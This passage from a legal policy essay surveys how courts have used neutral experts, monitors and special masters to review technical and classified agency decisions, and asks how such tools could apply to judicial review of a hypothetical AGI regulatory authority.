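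Arnold's view has considerable merit. The reviewers' advice to correct the counts was already in the record, and the Service had not explained why it left the graph uncorrected. An expert could help a judge find such unanswered objections in a long, technical record. That would be safer than asking the expert whether the agency's science was reasonable.

The same pumps also kill salmon. The National Marine Fisheries Service issued its own biological opinion in 2009, which also relied on raw counts. Water users sued, and the case again went to Wanger. This time he decided not to appoint an expert before ruling, and *Order re 706 Expert* (Wanger, 2010) announced the decision in a single sentence. In September 2011 he struck down much of the opinion.

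In *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority v. Locke* (December 2014), the Ninth Circuit reversed Wanger and upheld the agency's opinion in full. It held that he had gone beyond the *Lands Council* exceptions by admitting the parties' declarations and substituting their analysis for the agency's, and that the agency had discretion to use raw counts. Wanger was reversed on the raw counts in both cases, though he had neutral experts in only one.

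In the smelt case, the experts had helped Wanger understand a real weakness in the Service's analysis. But under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a weakness is not enough to set aside an agency's choice that is still reasonable. Wanger also could not protect his conclusion by calling it a finding of fact. An appeals court takes no evidence of its own, but in a case like this it reviews the agency's record afresh and owes no deference to the trial judge's view of the science.

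The exceptions remained available after both rulings. In a later suit by the National Wildlife Federation over another biological opinion, the defendants argued that the smelt and salmon decisions required the judge to exclude outside declarations. According to the legal research service Midpage, the court admitted them under strict limits, to help explain complex technical matters and identify factors the agency had omitted.

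## Proposals to give appeals courts their own scientific staff

Judge Wanger could appoint experts in the smelt case because the lawsuit began in his trial court. But challenges to major agency decisions often begin in a court of appeals, because many regulatory statutes provide for it. The cases about ethylene oxide and fine particles both started that way. In a court of appeals, three judges read the briefs and the administrative record and question the lawyers, but they hear no witnesses. Rule 706 is therefore of little use to them, since it covers the appointment of expert witnesses.

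The D.C. Circuit gets most of these cases. According to Ginsburg, in 2007 it received 54 percent of all appeals from federal agencies, excluding those from the immigration appeals board, the tax service and the labor board. It received about 67 percent of appeals from EPA and the agencies in charge of communications and energy. The documents lawyers pick out as most relevant can make a stack two feet high, and in one case they filled a box made for 5,000 sheets. Congress could easily route challenges against an AGI authority to the same court.

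Since the 1970s, judges and scholars have suggested several ways to give appeals judges their own scientific help. The proposals differ mainly in how much the helper would decide and whether the parties would see the advice.

### From one aide to a national office

Harold Leventhal, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote in 1974 that an appeals court needed "a kind of hybrid between a master and a scientific law clerk." This aide would help the judges understand the record but would not give evidence or settle technical disputes. The courts could recruit working scientists as aides or keep their own pool.

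Leventhal knew that an aide might have too much influence, but he expected the way appeals courts work to limit it. Three judges decide each case, so they would still bring different perspectives to a technical issue. They also ask only whether the agency had a rational basis for its decision, so an aide could explain the science without telling them which side was correct. Ginsburg, who quotes the proposal at length, doubts that three judges offer much protection if they all rely on the same aide.

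Joel Yellin, a research scientist at MIT, proposed a more powerful body, a permanent board of masters trained in both science and law. Appeals courts would refer technical questions to the board and accept its findings unless they were clearly erroneous. In *High technology and the courts* (1981), Yellin examined how judges had handled nuclear power and concluded that they could not follow the scientific arguments well enough to oversee the regulators. As an example, he later cited the D.C. Circuit's incorrect statement in 1974 that a large reactor accident could happen only if the emergency cooling system failed.

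Yellin's *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983) describes a second stage in which the masters, after answering the court's questions, would study the whole case, talk informally with other scientists, and report what they had learned for use in future lawsuits. Both stages would face legal objections today. The judges who ended Lessig's appointment as special master in the Microsoft case objected partly because the trial judge would have had to accept his findings unless they were clearly wrong. Informal talks with outside scientists could also introduce facts outside the record that the parties had no chance to answer. Yellin also wrote that any new institution should get its power from persuasive arguments, which is hard to reconcile with findings that judges must normally accept.

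Sheldon Trubatch's 1985 article *Informed Judicial Decisionmaking* contains the most detailed design. Trubatch had a doctorate and a law degree and worked in the legal office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He proposed a Judicial Office for Understanding Science and Technology, or JOUST, to serve every federal court. It would have a large group of technical experts and a small group of "facilitators" trained in both law and science.

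A judge would ask a question in legal terms, such as whether the record contained substantial evidence for a technical finding. A facilitator would turn it into a precise request for the experts, who would search the record. The facilitator would then put their answer into a form the judge could use. Judges would get a memorandum before the lawyers argued the case and could ask for more help afterward.

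The memorandum would explain the science, identify where it was uncertain, and describe how the agency had dealt with that uncertainty. It would also warn the judge about evidence the agency had passed over and arguments that sound reasonable to a layperson but an expert would recognize as irrelevant. The experts could complete a calculation if it followed directly from material in the record.

Trubatch's proposal was designed to keep the experts within the record, with one exception. They would have to support every statement with a citation, and the facilitators would check the citations for signs that an expert had drawn on private knowledge. The office could also send its reports to the parties for comment. The exception was that the office could show judges important studies from outside the record if a specialist agency should already have known about them.

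He had seen a similar arrangement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where lawyer-scientists stood between the commissioners and their technical advisors. Some readers of his drafts still doubted that such an arrangement would keep experts from swaying judges. He suggested a trial of two or three years, limited to cases about one family of hazardous chemicals. The judges who had used the office would then say whether it had helped.

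In the smelt case, an office like this would probably have found the outside reviewers' unanswered advice about the fish counts. It might also have caught the Ninth Circuit's misreading of the passage about a jump at 5,000 cubic feet per second.

Trubatch also wanted JOUST to find support for the agency that its own lawyers had missed. This creates the opposite risk, because a helpful scientist with the whole record could easily supply reasons the agency never gave, and the Chenery doctrine forbids judges to use such reasons.

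Justice Breyer, who had urged trial judges to use neutral experts in his *Joiner* opinion, extended the idea to appeals courts in a 2003 lecture. He was concerned about cases that depend on sophisticated economics, in fields such as telecommunications. The parties might suggest experts for the court and could respond with experts of their own. Breyer thought this could help judges find "the outer bounds of what is reasonable," which is roughly their task in arbitrary-and-capricious review. He stopped short of recommending it for the Supreme Court.

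The newest proposal is a response to *Loper Bright*. In *Scientific and Technical Expertise After Loper Bright*, the law professor Sapna Kumar (2025) argues that the decision forces generalist judges to deal with scientific concepts they are poorly equipped to understand. She warns that it could increase their workload or, worse, lead them to fall back on partisan preferences. She proposes that Congress expressly delegate more questions of interpretation to agencies, where the Constitution allows it, and let appeals courts hire neutral experts with relevant backgrounds for administrative cases.

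The Supreme Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, but it also cited Article III of the Constitution to support the view that judges must interpret statutes independently. Kumar's constitutional argument is that neutral experts would help judges do that.

### The tutorial in the Microsoft case

In his 2010 article, Ginsburg replies to Leventhal and Breyer and mentions the designs of Yellin and Trubatch only in a footnote. He thinks experts on appeal would conflict with the adversary system, take over part of the judge's job, undercut agencies, weaken the generalist judiciary, and prove unworkable.

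His objection concerning the adversary system is that the parties could neither hear nor challenge what an expert told the judges in private. His own court faced this problem in October 2000, while preparing to hear Microsoft's appeal in the broad antitrust case the government had brought in 1998. One issue was whether Internet Explorer was so closely integrated with Windows that removing it would cripple the operating system. The judges proposed that an independent expert teach them the fundamentals of computing before the lawyers argued the case. Both sides agreed that a session could be useful, but they worried that the expert would touch on disputed issues and asked to preview the presentation. The court then dropped the idea.

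Ginsburg believes that a preview would probably have led to a mini-trial, with one side or the other challenging much of what the expert said. This is a guess, since the court never tried one. The lawyers' reaction is good evidence that parties will not trust a lesson they cannot check, but weaker evidence against a written report that both sides can correct, which Trubatch had suggested. Ginsburg also describes Breyer's experts as advising in confidence, but Breyer wanted the parties to be able to answer them, which they could hardly do without knowing what the experts had said.

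The rules on private contact already produce some odd results. According to Trubatch, Judge Wald read twelve books from the Library of Congress to understand how a hydroelectric dam works, but she could not have discussed dams for five minutes with an expert unconnected to the case.

Wald still opposed Yellin's masters because she thought they would weaken the adversary system. She preferred to call the lawyers and their experts back after oral argument for informal questions, when the judge writing the opinion would know what she didn't understand. Wald also liked Leventhal's idea of letting the parties comment on a draft opinion before the court issued it. Both steps require few resources and leave the parties free to correct each other. A round of comments would almost certainly have caught the error in Justice Gorsuch's opinion in the smog case, which referred to nitrous oxide, or laughing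 gas, instead of nitrogen oxides.

Yellin thought courts should try Wald's informal questioning, but he doubted appeals judges could spare enough time for it to make a big difference. He was also less attached to the adversary system than she was. He thought hostile questioning by lawyers discourages scientists from taking part and does little to make a technical decision legitimate. One of the scientists on the breast implant panel had a similar complaint. The argument is more convincing for a general pollution rule than for a decision to refuse one company a license, because the company then has a strong claim to answer everything the judges hear.

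### Explanation and judgment

Ginsburg's worry about judicial power is more serious. An expert hired by the court might in effect decide the case, despite having neither the Senate confirmation nor the life tenure of a federal judge.

Ginsburg has no objection to an expert who explains how a hydraulic pump works, because the judge could look that up. But appeals judges more often have to decide questions such as whether carmakers can cut emissions by a given amount within a few years. The agency says they can, the industry disagrees, and nobody knows for sure. An expert who helped with that question would be giving the judges her opinion and perhaps weighing safety against fuel economy for them. A law clerk with a science degree could also sway a judge, but Ginsburg regards that as an occasional failure on the judge's part, whereas a court that hires an expert is asking to be influenced.

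Leventhal answered that a judge who understands the record with help is better than one who must "grab, or stab" at it without any. The smelt case gives some support to both Leventhal and Ginsburg. Wanger's questions to his experts drifted from seeking explanations to seeking judgments, as Ginsburg would have predicted. But the Ninth Circuit's misreading was a plain mistake about a document's contents, and an aide with no opinion on the flow limits could have corrected it. Judges seem to need simple explanations more often than Ginsburg allows, since he writes as though they were hardly worth hiring anyone for.

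*Loper Bright* makes this objection harder for Kumar to answer. A neutral expert would make judges less dependent on the agency, but a judge who adopts the expert's reading of a statute because she can't follow the science is still not interpreting it independently. Kumar's plan is easier to defend if the expert only explains the biochemistry of proteins and the judge decides what Congress meant by "protein."

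### What Loper Bright changed

Only one of Ginsburg's five objections, the one about undercutting agencies, relied on the Chevron doctrine, and only in part. He argued that judges with their own expert would substitute the expert's views for the agency's when the law required them to defer. Judges no longer owe agencies deference on what a statute means, so an expert who helps with that question doesn't deprive the agency of any deference it is still owed. The record rule is also less of an obstacle on that question, because judges interpreting statutes already consult dictionaries and briefs from outside groups.

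His point about technical judgments still stands. Foley Hoag's *Does Loper Bright Mean the End of Deference to Agency Expertise* points out that the *Loper Bright* opinion says courts must review an agency's policymaking and factfinding deferentially.

Some questions fall between the two. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* defends the new approach but acknowledges that courts have not settled how much respect an agency deserves when its reading of a statute rests on scientific facts. A neutral expert would be most useful on these questions, but they also make it hardest to say whether she would be intruding on the agency's job.

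Ginsburg also argued that many technical decisions involve a choice between values, which officials who answer to voters, at least indirectly, should make. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses a dam, for example, it must give "equal consideration" to power, wildlife and recreation. No one can measure whether it has done so, and the court accepts any plausible explanation from the agency that fits the statute and the record. Ginsburg concluded that an expert would either have nothing important to add or would offer a competing explanation, which the judges should ignore but probably wouldn't.

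He overlooked the possibility that the expert might show that the agency's account doesn't fit its own data. Wald did this herself when she found mistakes in EPA's arithmetic. Even a deferential judge must check whether a technical explanation is plausible, which she can't do without understanding it.

### Generalists and practical problems

Ginsburg's defense of generalist judges does not depend on Chevron. Lawyers who appear before generalists have to explain technology in plain language, and the judges have to write opinions that the public can follow. Anthony Oettinger, who ran a program on information technology policy at Harvard, told Ginsburg that he looked for clear descriptions of complicated technology in court opinions rather than technical journals. A generalist may also notice that the law on sharing telephone networks resembles the law on sharing gas pipelines.

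These are good arguments against a specialized court, but they are much weaker against a scientific aide, because a judge who consults a chemist about one case will still hear cases on other subjects. Ginsburg is more persuasive when he warns that specialists tend to adopt an industry's point of view. The recruiters for the breast implant panel found that many toxicologists had worked for the manufacturers, and a permanent scientific office would have to recruit from similar groups.

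His practical objections also still apply. In a dispute over what a telephone company may charge its competitors, the court might need an engineer, an economist or an accountant, and it takes some expertise to know which. Judges would have to choose by credentials because they can't assess a candidate's research. If a field has rival schools of thought, the court might want an expert from each, and those experts would then repeat the parties' dispute in private.

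These problems mainly affect a court that hires a new expert for each case. Permanent staff could work out which specialist a case required, and Trubatch's facilitators would have been well suited to this. He also noted that the Federal Circuit already had technical assistants who served all its judges. That court hears many patent cases, so it can predict the expertise it will need better than the D.C. Circuit can.

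Ginsburg has more confidence in judges than in experts, and one of his examples supports him. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down new limits on truck drivers' hours because the agency had not properly considered the drivers' health. The judges also questioned why the agency had raised the daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven, when statistics showed that the risk of a crash climbs steeply after the eighth hour. They spotted these problems without a scientist's help, but a flaw inside the statistical model would have been much harder for them to see.

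### The response from Congress and the courts

Neither Congress nor the courts of appeals have taken up these ideas on any scale. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1979), considered a separate environmental court in a report on the scientific and technical information available to EPA. It concluded that such a court did not seem warranted because existing courts seemed able to handle technical evidence well enough to review the process an agency had followed. Ginsburg wrote in 2010 that Leventhal's proposal had not caught on in the courts or among scholars.

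*Loper Bright* revived the discussion. Physics Today's *Supreme Court decision puts focus on science education for judges* reports that organizations that train judges began considering whether to offer federal judges and their staffs more scientific resources. Michelle Benedetto Neitz's *Ready or Not* (2025) also proposes better training, as well as technology advisors in judges' chambers and a specialized "Tech Court." In testimony to a Senate committee, Schwartz, a former member of Congress, concentrated on helping legislators write clearer statutes, which would reduce disputes about meaning but not the amount of science judges have to read.

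The extra work that Kumar fears may also be modest. Catherine Eagles, a chief judge in the federal trial courts, said in a discussion published by Judicature (2025) that lawyers always tell her a new Supreme Court decision changes the law a lot, and that at least half the time it doesn't. Courts in her circuit had discussed *Loper Bright* in about 20 decisions by then, and in half of them said it did not apply. If that pattern holds, appeals judges will need scientific help more often to understand the record behind a decision they must defer to than to interpret a statute.

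Yellin also proposed improving the record by giving each agency two planning groups, one grounded in economics and the other in biology. Both would answer the same policy question separately, and their findings would go into the public record. Without hiring anyone, judges could then see where the agency's specialists disagreed. An AGI authority could similarly use two teams of evaluators, although it might struggle to recruit enough specialists for even one team.

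## Court officers inside the executive branch and its secrets

A scientific office like the one Trubatch proposed would help a judge understand what an agency had sent her, but it could not tell her what the agency had left out or whether the staff privately doubted the tests they relied on. To learn that, she would need someone inside the agency. American judges have occasionally put someone there, sometimes with the government's agreement and sometimes over its strong objection.

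### The monitor at the Interior Department

An 1887 law divided tribal land into individual plots, which the federal government held in trust for their Native American owners. The Interior Department kept the income from timber, grazing and oil leases in individual accounts. Account holders sued in 1996, and in 1999 Royce Lamberth, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled that the government had breached its duties as trustee. The D.C. Circuit agreed in February 2001. The department did not know how many accounts it managed or how much money should have been in each.

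A judge who supervises a technical project through written reports can be misled even when nobody intends it. Lamberth left the repairs to the department but ordered it to report to him every three months. Several reports were much too optimistic about new software for tracking the trust property, and one gave a positive picture of a system that was nowhere near ready. Interior then hired a consulting firm to examine the project, and in the next report Secretary Gale Norton conceded that the earlier ones had been inadequate. The appeals court later saw no finding that she had known they were misleading.

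In April 2001 Lamberth appointed Joseph Kieffer as "court monitor" for at least a year. The department consented, hoping to spend more on reform and less on litigation. According to *Cobell v. Norton* (Ginsburg, 2003), Kieffer was to review all the department's work on trust reform and report on anything else he thought relevant. He could visit any office, question any employee and talk privately with everyone involved. The department paid his fees.

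Kieffer's reports were harsh, and when his year ended Interior would accept a second term only on conditions. It wanted to limit him to reviewing the department's efforts to repair the breaches Lamberth had found, and anything that would delay a proper accounting. Lamberth agreed to some but not all of the conditions and reappointed him on April 15, 2002.

Four days later Kieffer went to an internal meeting that the deputy secretary had requested. The account holders' lawyers were not there. Officials were quarreling over the role of the special trustee, whose office Congress had created inside the department to oversee the reforms. Kieffer told the deputy secretary his concerns about the department's conduct and tried to get the two sides to work together. The meeting grew heated and settled nothing. Kieffer then reported to Lamberth that the department was unwilling to fully accept the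 special trustee's role.

Interior asked Lamberth to remove him. In September 2002 Lamberth instead promoted him to "special master-monitor" and put him in charge of the exchange of evidence. That month Lamberth also held Norton and an assistant secretary in contempt of court.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the reappointment, the promotion and the contempt findings in July 2003. Ginsburg, who later argued against giving appeals judges their own scientific experts, wrote the opinion. He first rejected the account holders' claim that Interior's 2001 consent had no time limit. He called the claim "absurd" because the original order let the parties object to an extension.

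Without consent, Lamberth could rely only on a court's inherent power. Ginsburg required either a historical practice or proof that some undoubted power of the court would be useless without a monitor, and he found neither. Technical advisors pass this test more easily because Brandeis's 1920 opinion and centuries of practice by maritime judges support their use.

Ginsburg's larger objection was to the kind of work Kieffer did. Ginsburg compared him to an inspector general, a federal department's internal watchdog, except that Kieffer reported to the judge. Kieffer had become "something like a party himself" instead of resolving disputes that the parties brought to him. Such an investigator was "unknown to our adversarial legal system," and letting him intrude into a department's internal affairs also violated the separation of powers. Interior had complained that he was interfering with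 its private deliberations, which the law partly protects. Ginsburg did not decide whether that complaint was correct, because Interior needed only a serious reason for refusing consent, which almost any agency could give. But he called the holding narrow and tied to unusual facts.

Broad access alone would not have invalidated the appointment. Ginsburg contrasted it with a Texas prison case in which a special master and several monitors had unlimited access to the premises and records and could interview staff and inmates in confidence. But they could only check whether officials were obeying a detailed court order, and could not tell anyone how to run a prison. Lamberth had issued no such order for Kieffer to enforce.

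Kieffer's promotion to special master failed for a separate reason. He had formed firm opinions about the department, partly in private conversations, so a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. The private meetings in the Illinois mental health case had caused a similar problem. A monitor who does his job well learns what the staff really think, and that knowledge makes him unfit to judge the dispute.

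Another special master in the same litigation acted more like a technical expert. He examined the security of Interior's computers, visited one of its facilities, and reported that the department had known about widespread weaknesses for more than a decade. According to Lamberth, the department disputed none of the underlying facts. Lamberth relied on the report when he found that Norton had misled him about computer security, but Ginsburg saw nothing in it that directly contradicted the department's statements. An inspector can apparently find a real technical problem inside an agency without proving that anyone lied about it.

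Lamberth tried again in September 2003, with a new monitor who would have "unlimited access" to the department's facilities and all relevant information. He copied the limits from the Texas case almost word for word. Williams (2004), in *Cobell v. Norton*, rejected this monitor too. The D.C. Circuit had just cancelled most of the order the monitor was supposed to enforce, because judges reviewing an agency may correct specific unlawful acts and delays but may not take over a whole program. The rest of the order was too simple to justify a monitor.

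Williams did not rule out monitors altogether. If Lamberth later ordered specific remedies for specific violations, he could appoint someone to oversee them, and a monitor might suit a case where compliance is hard to measure or hard for outsiders to observe. An AGI authority could well be such a case, but a judge would first have to find that it had broken the law. Williams also upheld the part of the order that made Interior finish a detailed plan for managing the trust. Judges can therefore make an agency tell them more about itself, although Lamberth had appointed monitors because he no longer trusted what the agency told him.

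### The hostage rescue files

A judge can read classified documents herself, but anyone who helps her normally needs a security clearance, and the executive branch decides who gets one.

In 1981 the Washington Post asked the Defense Department for its files on the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers properly classified information. The department withheld all or part of about 2,000 documents, totaling 14,000 pages. The Post dropped out of the resulting lawsuit because of the expense, but Scott Armstrong, a reporter, continued it.

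Judge Louis Oberdorfer did not have time to read 14,000 pages, and clearing his law clerks could have taken months. The department offered him a random sample, but he preferred to appoint a special master who already held "sufficient clearance" or had held it recently. In January 1988 he chose Kenneth Bass, a Washington lawyer who had held a top-secret clearance while working on intelligence policy at the Justice Department. The executive branch had therefore vetted Bass for its own purposes years before Oberdorfer appointed him.

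The Defense Department asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel Bass's appointment, partly because the files were so sensitive, though it did not question his integrity or qualifications. The court refused, with one judge dissenting (Wald 1988, *In Re United States Department of Defense*). Wald stressed that Bass would decide little. He was to pick a representative sample and summarize the arguments each side had made or could make, and Oberdorfer had forbidden him to recommend an outcome. Both sides could challenge his report. Wald also pointed out that a random sample might miss unusual documents, and that the government might pick a "representative" sample that suited its own case. Using one cleared specialist would also expose the secrets to fewer people than clearing several clerks.

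Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting, argued that Rule 53 allowed a master only when exceptional conditions *required* one, and Oberdorfer had not yet tried anything simpler. Starr suspected that the real reason for the appointment was distrust of the government, and thought Oberdorfer should say so if it was. This is a reasonable demand, but some distrust is hard to avoid when one side holds all the documents and the other may not see them.

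Bass read the whole collection and selected 28 documents. *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense* (Oberdorfer, 1991) describes in detail his report of December 1989, which sorted the disputed material into five groups. One group consisted of "open secrets" that everyone supposedly knew, and another of information the government had released by accident. Bass worked out from the markings on the documents that officials had classified many of them after the Post's request. A presidential order required a senior official to review each such document personally, and it was not clear that anyone had.

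The department satisfied Oberdorfer that a general had done so. But it conceded that many documents lacked the proper markings, and it set out to correct all 2,000. It also released the only document in the accidental group, the transcript of a general's background briefing to reporters. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) notes that the papers released after Bass's review included the text of an Associated Press news report. The department had never mentioned in its written justifications that it was withholding a news story.

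Judges rarely look this closely at classified records. In a sample of FOIA cases about such records, Perlin found courts upheld the government 76.2 percent of the time even when its written justification was substandard. The quality of the justification made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. This suggests that a person who reads the documents can help a court a great deal, even without deciding anything.

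Bass's success had limits. Oberdorfer accepted most of what the department said about the danger of releasing its plans, because courts defer heavily to the government on that subject. Bass was also a lawyer checking legal categories and procedures, and nobody asked him whether the rescue plan had been a good one. A similar master in a case about an AGI authority could probably tell a judge whether a secret test report supported its public summary, but the quality of the test itself would be much more contentious.

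### The Mar-a-Lago documents

In August 2022 the FBI searched Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's home in Florida, and took about 13,000 documents, more than 100 of them marked as classified. Trump asked a federal court to have a special master review them, and Judge Aileen Cannon agreed. Both sides accepted Raymond Dearie, a senior federal trial judge from New York, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion for Partial Stay Pending Appeal* (2022). Dearie had unusual experience with government secrets. The Daily Wire's *Judge Names Trump Pick for Special Master* mentions that he had served for seven years on the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance.

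The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Appointing Special Master* (2022) gave the special master, Raymond Dearie, access to everything the FBI had seized, starting with the classified documents. He was to recommend which papers were personal, which were presidential records, and which were privileged. Trump's lawyers could inspect the classified papers under his supervision if they met the clearance requirements. Judge Cannon set no such requirement for Dearie. He could speak privately with her or with either side. Both sides had five days to object to his recommendations, and she would decide any objections afresh. Trump had to pay the full cost of the special master's work.

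The government had agreed to Dearie's appointment but would not show him the classified documents. It appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and won within a week. *Trump v. United States* (2022) relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court held that the agency responsible for classified information has broad discretion over who may see it. Courts should therefore order an outside review "in only the most extraordinary circumstances." The judges accepted that letting Dearie and Trump's lawyers examine the papers would itself do the government irreparable harm, though they did not suggest that Dearie was untrustworthy.

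Cannon removed the provisions on classified documents the next day (Pompilio, 2022, *Cannon Strikes Two Provisions of Special Master Order*). Trump asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The government replied that it had sought relief only from the parts of Cannon's order that did the most serious and immediate harm (U.S. government, 2022), and the justices denied his request in October.

The rest of the review ended on December 1, when the Eleventh Circuit held in *Donald J. Trump v. USA* (2022) that Cannon had never had the power to hear the case. A court may interfere with a criminal investigation at that stage only in exceptional circumstances, above all when the government has shown "callous disregard" for someone's constitutional rights. Cannon had found no compelling evidence of that. A special master has no authority if the judge who appointed him has none, so Dearie could not continue.

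The December ruling should matter little to an AGI authority, because Congress has given courts the power to review agencies. The September ruling is more of a threat. It was preliminary and the court did not publish it as a precedent, but its reasoning would apply to many classified files. Wald did not mention *Egan* in her ruling about Bass, though the Supreme Court had decided it earlier that year, so government lawyers objecting to a master like Bass today would have an argument that she never answered.

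The best reply is probably that FOIA required Oberdorfer to decide for himself whether each document was exempt, so he had to examine at least some of them. Cannon had no comparable instruction from Congress and relied on her general powers to do what was fair.

### Advisors to the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, on which Dearie had served, hears government applications to conduct intelligence surveillance. It works largely in secret, and the government is usually the only party. Critics worried that its judges heard no opposing view on difficult legal questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts*. In 2015 Congress created a standing list of outside advisors, called *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. The law requires at least five, and the court had designated twelve by 2023, according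 to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*.

The presiding judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and its appeals court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, choose a list of advisors with legal or technical expertise. Advisors must be eligible for access to classified information, a condition quoted in the surveillance court's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2020). Because the executive controls clearances, it can in effect keep a candidate off the list. Once an advisor is on the list, the judges can appoint them to a case quickly. In February 2016, the appeals court received a legal question from the surveillance court and appointed the lawyer Marc Zwillinger five days later in its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016).

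Several of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's advisors are technologists. The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists a specialist in digital forensics and a co-founder of a computer security company, both designated in 2018, and two more technologists designated in 2021. In 2024 Congress told the court to appoint an advisor, unless it had a reason not to, for its regular reviews of the government's main program for collecting foreigners' communications inside the United States. The court designated more advisors in February 2026.

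These advisors work on issues that the court picks, and they depend largely on the government's filings. Unlike Kieffer, they do not tour intelligence agencies or sit in on meetings, so they may never learn about a problem that the government leaves out. The government can dispute what they say, but the people under surveillance cannot, because they normally don't know that the case exists. An advisor might be the only person in the proceeding who argues for those people's interests, which is a rather different job from a neutral expert's.

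### What Congress could change

The government has tolerated outsiders reading its secrets when it had already vetted them and they worked for a court that Congress had directed to review the material. It opposed the use of Bass and lost, but he had a security clearance and a very limited task. It has won challenges to a monitor who investigated widely within a department without its consent, and to a distinguished judge who was to see classified papers without a statute authorizing the review.

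Congress could set up a list of cleared AI specialists for courts reviewing an AGI authority, modeled on the surveillance court's list. Judges would not have to wait for clearances, and they would have a better answer to *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court said that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on national security matters unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. But the executive would still control the clearances and could refuse one to a specialist it expected to be critical. The people who already had clearances would often be those who had worked for the authority or its contractors, so the only experts allowed to see the evidence could be ones who had helped produce it.

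Experts on a list would also have no right to see more than the administrative record. Congress could require the authority to put its complete test results in the record, with the secret parts under seal, along with any written objections from its technical staff. Agencies normally keep such objections out of the record as part of their private deliberations, so the statute would have to require them explicitly. A judge could learn from the objections where the staff disagreed, without anyone sitting in on their meetings, but staff might write fewer objections if they knew a court would read them.

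A monitor like Kieffer would be harder to create by statute. Congress could give judges the power that Ginsburg could not find in history or necessity, but he also relied on the separation of powers, which a statute cannot override. Congress could more safely put a technically trained inspector general inside the authority and require her to send her findings to any court reviewing its decisions. She would belong to the executive branch, so she could attend the meetings without raising Ginsburg's objection, but the president might be able to dismiss her.

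## The science court: what Kantrowitz proposed

Rule 706 experts, technical advisors and special masters all help a judge who is not a scientist. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted scientists to do the judging, though only on disputed questions of scientific fact. He presented the idea to Congress in March 1967 and published it the same year in the journal *Science*. He intended it mainly for legislators and agencies rather than courts, since they also have to act on science they can't assess.

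### Where the idea came from

Kantrowitz was concerned about what he called "mixed decisions," which depend partly on new science and partly on political or moral choices. Officials often have to make them before scientists agree on the facts. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) lists supersonic flights, the pesticide DDT and nuclear power among the issues of the period. Governments usually consulted a committee of scientific advisors, but Kantrowitz thought the members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to answer to the public.

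His alternative rested on three principles. Scientists would settle the factual part of a decision separately from the political and moral part. The people who judged the facts would not argue for either side, since an advocate can't be expected to weigh his own case objectively. The judges would publish their results so that anyone could use or criticize them. The article attracted little attention. In 1975 Kantrowitz published a second version, which let the advocates cross-examine each other and called for a group of distinguished people who would devote themselves to judging.

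By then Kantrowitz had an ally in Mazur, a sociologist who recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that he came to the idea independently while comparing the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. He noticed that the experts mostly talked past each other. To the public, himself included, they seemed no more reliable than psychiatrists testifying in court. The New York Times would print an advertisement listing hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power, and on another day one listing hundreds in favor.

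In 1973 Mazur suggested that the experts confront each other before a panel of scientifically trained judges. The judges could decide how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not how many a society should accept in return for electricity. The physicist Hans Bethe told him about Kantrowitz. Mazur later admitted that his proposal was essentially the same as Kantrowitz's, and thought that Kantrowitz had simply been more certain it would work.

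Kantrowitz persuaded the Ford administration to set up a task force on the idea. He chaired it and arranged a seat for Mazur. The two men drafted most of its interim report, which *Science* published in August 1976 without peer review. Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment," but a journalist had called the proposal a "science court" that February, and that name stuck. Mazur thought the name did real damage because it reminded people of Galileo's trial.

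### The procedure of 1976

The task force wanted to start with a few experimental cases, each about an important public decision where experts disagreed on the facts. It suggested that the National Science Foundation pay for the first one. The court would invite interested groups to apply to argue each side. It would choose these advocates, whom the report called "case managers," much as the government chooses contractors.

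Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes the report's rules for judges. The judges would be established experts in fields adjacent to the one in dispute, with no prior leaning toward either side. The recruiters for the breast implant panel followed a similar rule twenty years later. A referee would run the proceedings. The task force wanted a scientist in this role, advised by a lawyer, so that the scientific community would keep full responsibility for the procedure.

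Next, the case managers would break the policy dispute down into statements of fact and exchange them, along with supporting documents. Each side would accept or challenge each of the other's statements. Any statement both sides accepted would count as settled, so the court would produce a useful result before the hearing began. Mazur considered this list of agreed facts the task force's most important addition.

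Much of the work at this stage would be wording the claims. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) gives the example of a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year has harmful effects. To reject it, judges would need evidence about every possible kind of harm, so the claim could survive even if apple juice were safe. In a real case, a critic of supersonic aircraft had proposed asking whether there was "probable cause" to think that their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent." "Probable cause" gave judges no clear standard, and even a tiny reduction would have satisfied "up to 20 percent."

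Mazur tried out the role of referee in a dispute over high-voltage power lines. Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, first claimed that the electromagnetic fields "can cause biological effects" in people. Opposing experts objected that nobody could test this claim. The revised claim, which a study could disprove, predicted that people who had lived with the field of a specified line for as little as five years would differ from others in growth, stress, heart function and several other measurable ways. One expert still wanted it to state the field's strength and list every measurement, and Mazur agreed that these additions would improve it.

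The statements still in dispute would go to a public hearing, where each case manager could cross-examine the other's position. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, describes the questioning as fairly informal and says it could take place in writing. The judges would then publish a report with the agreed statements, their opinions on the challenged ones, and a list of points on which there was too little evidence for a finding. They could also suggest research to fill the gaps.

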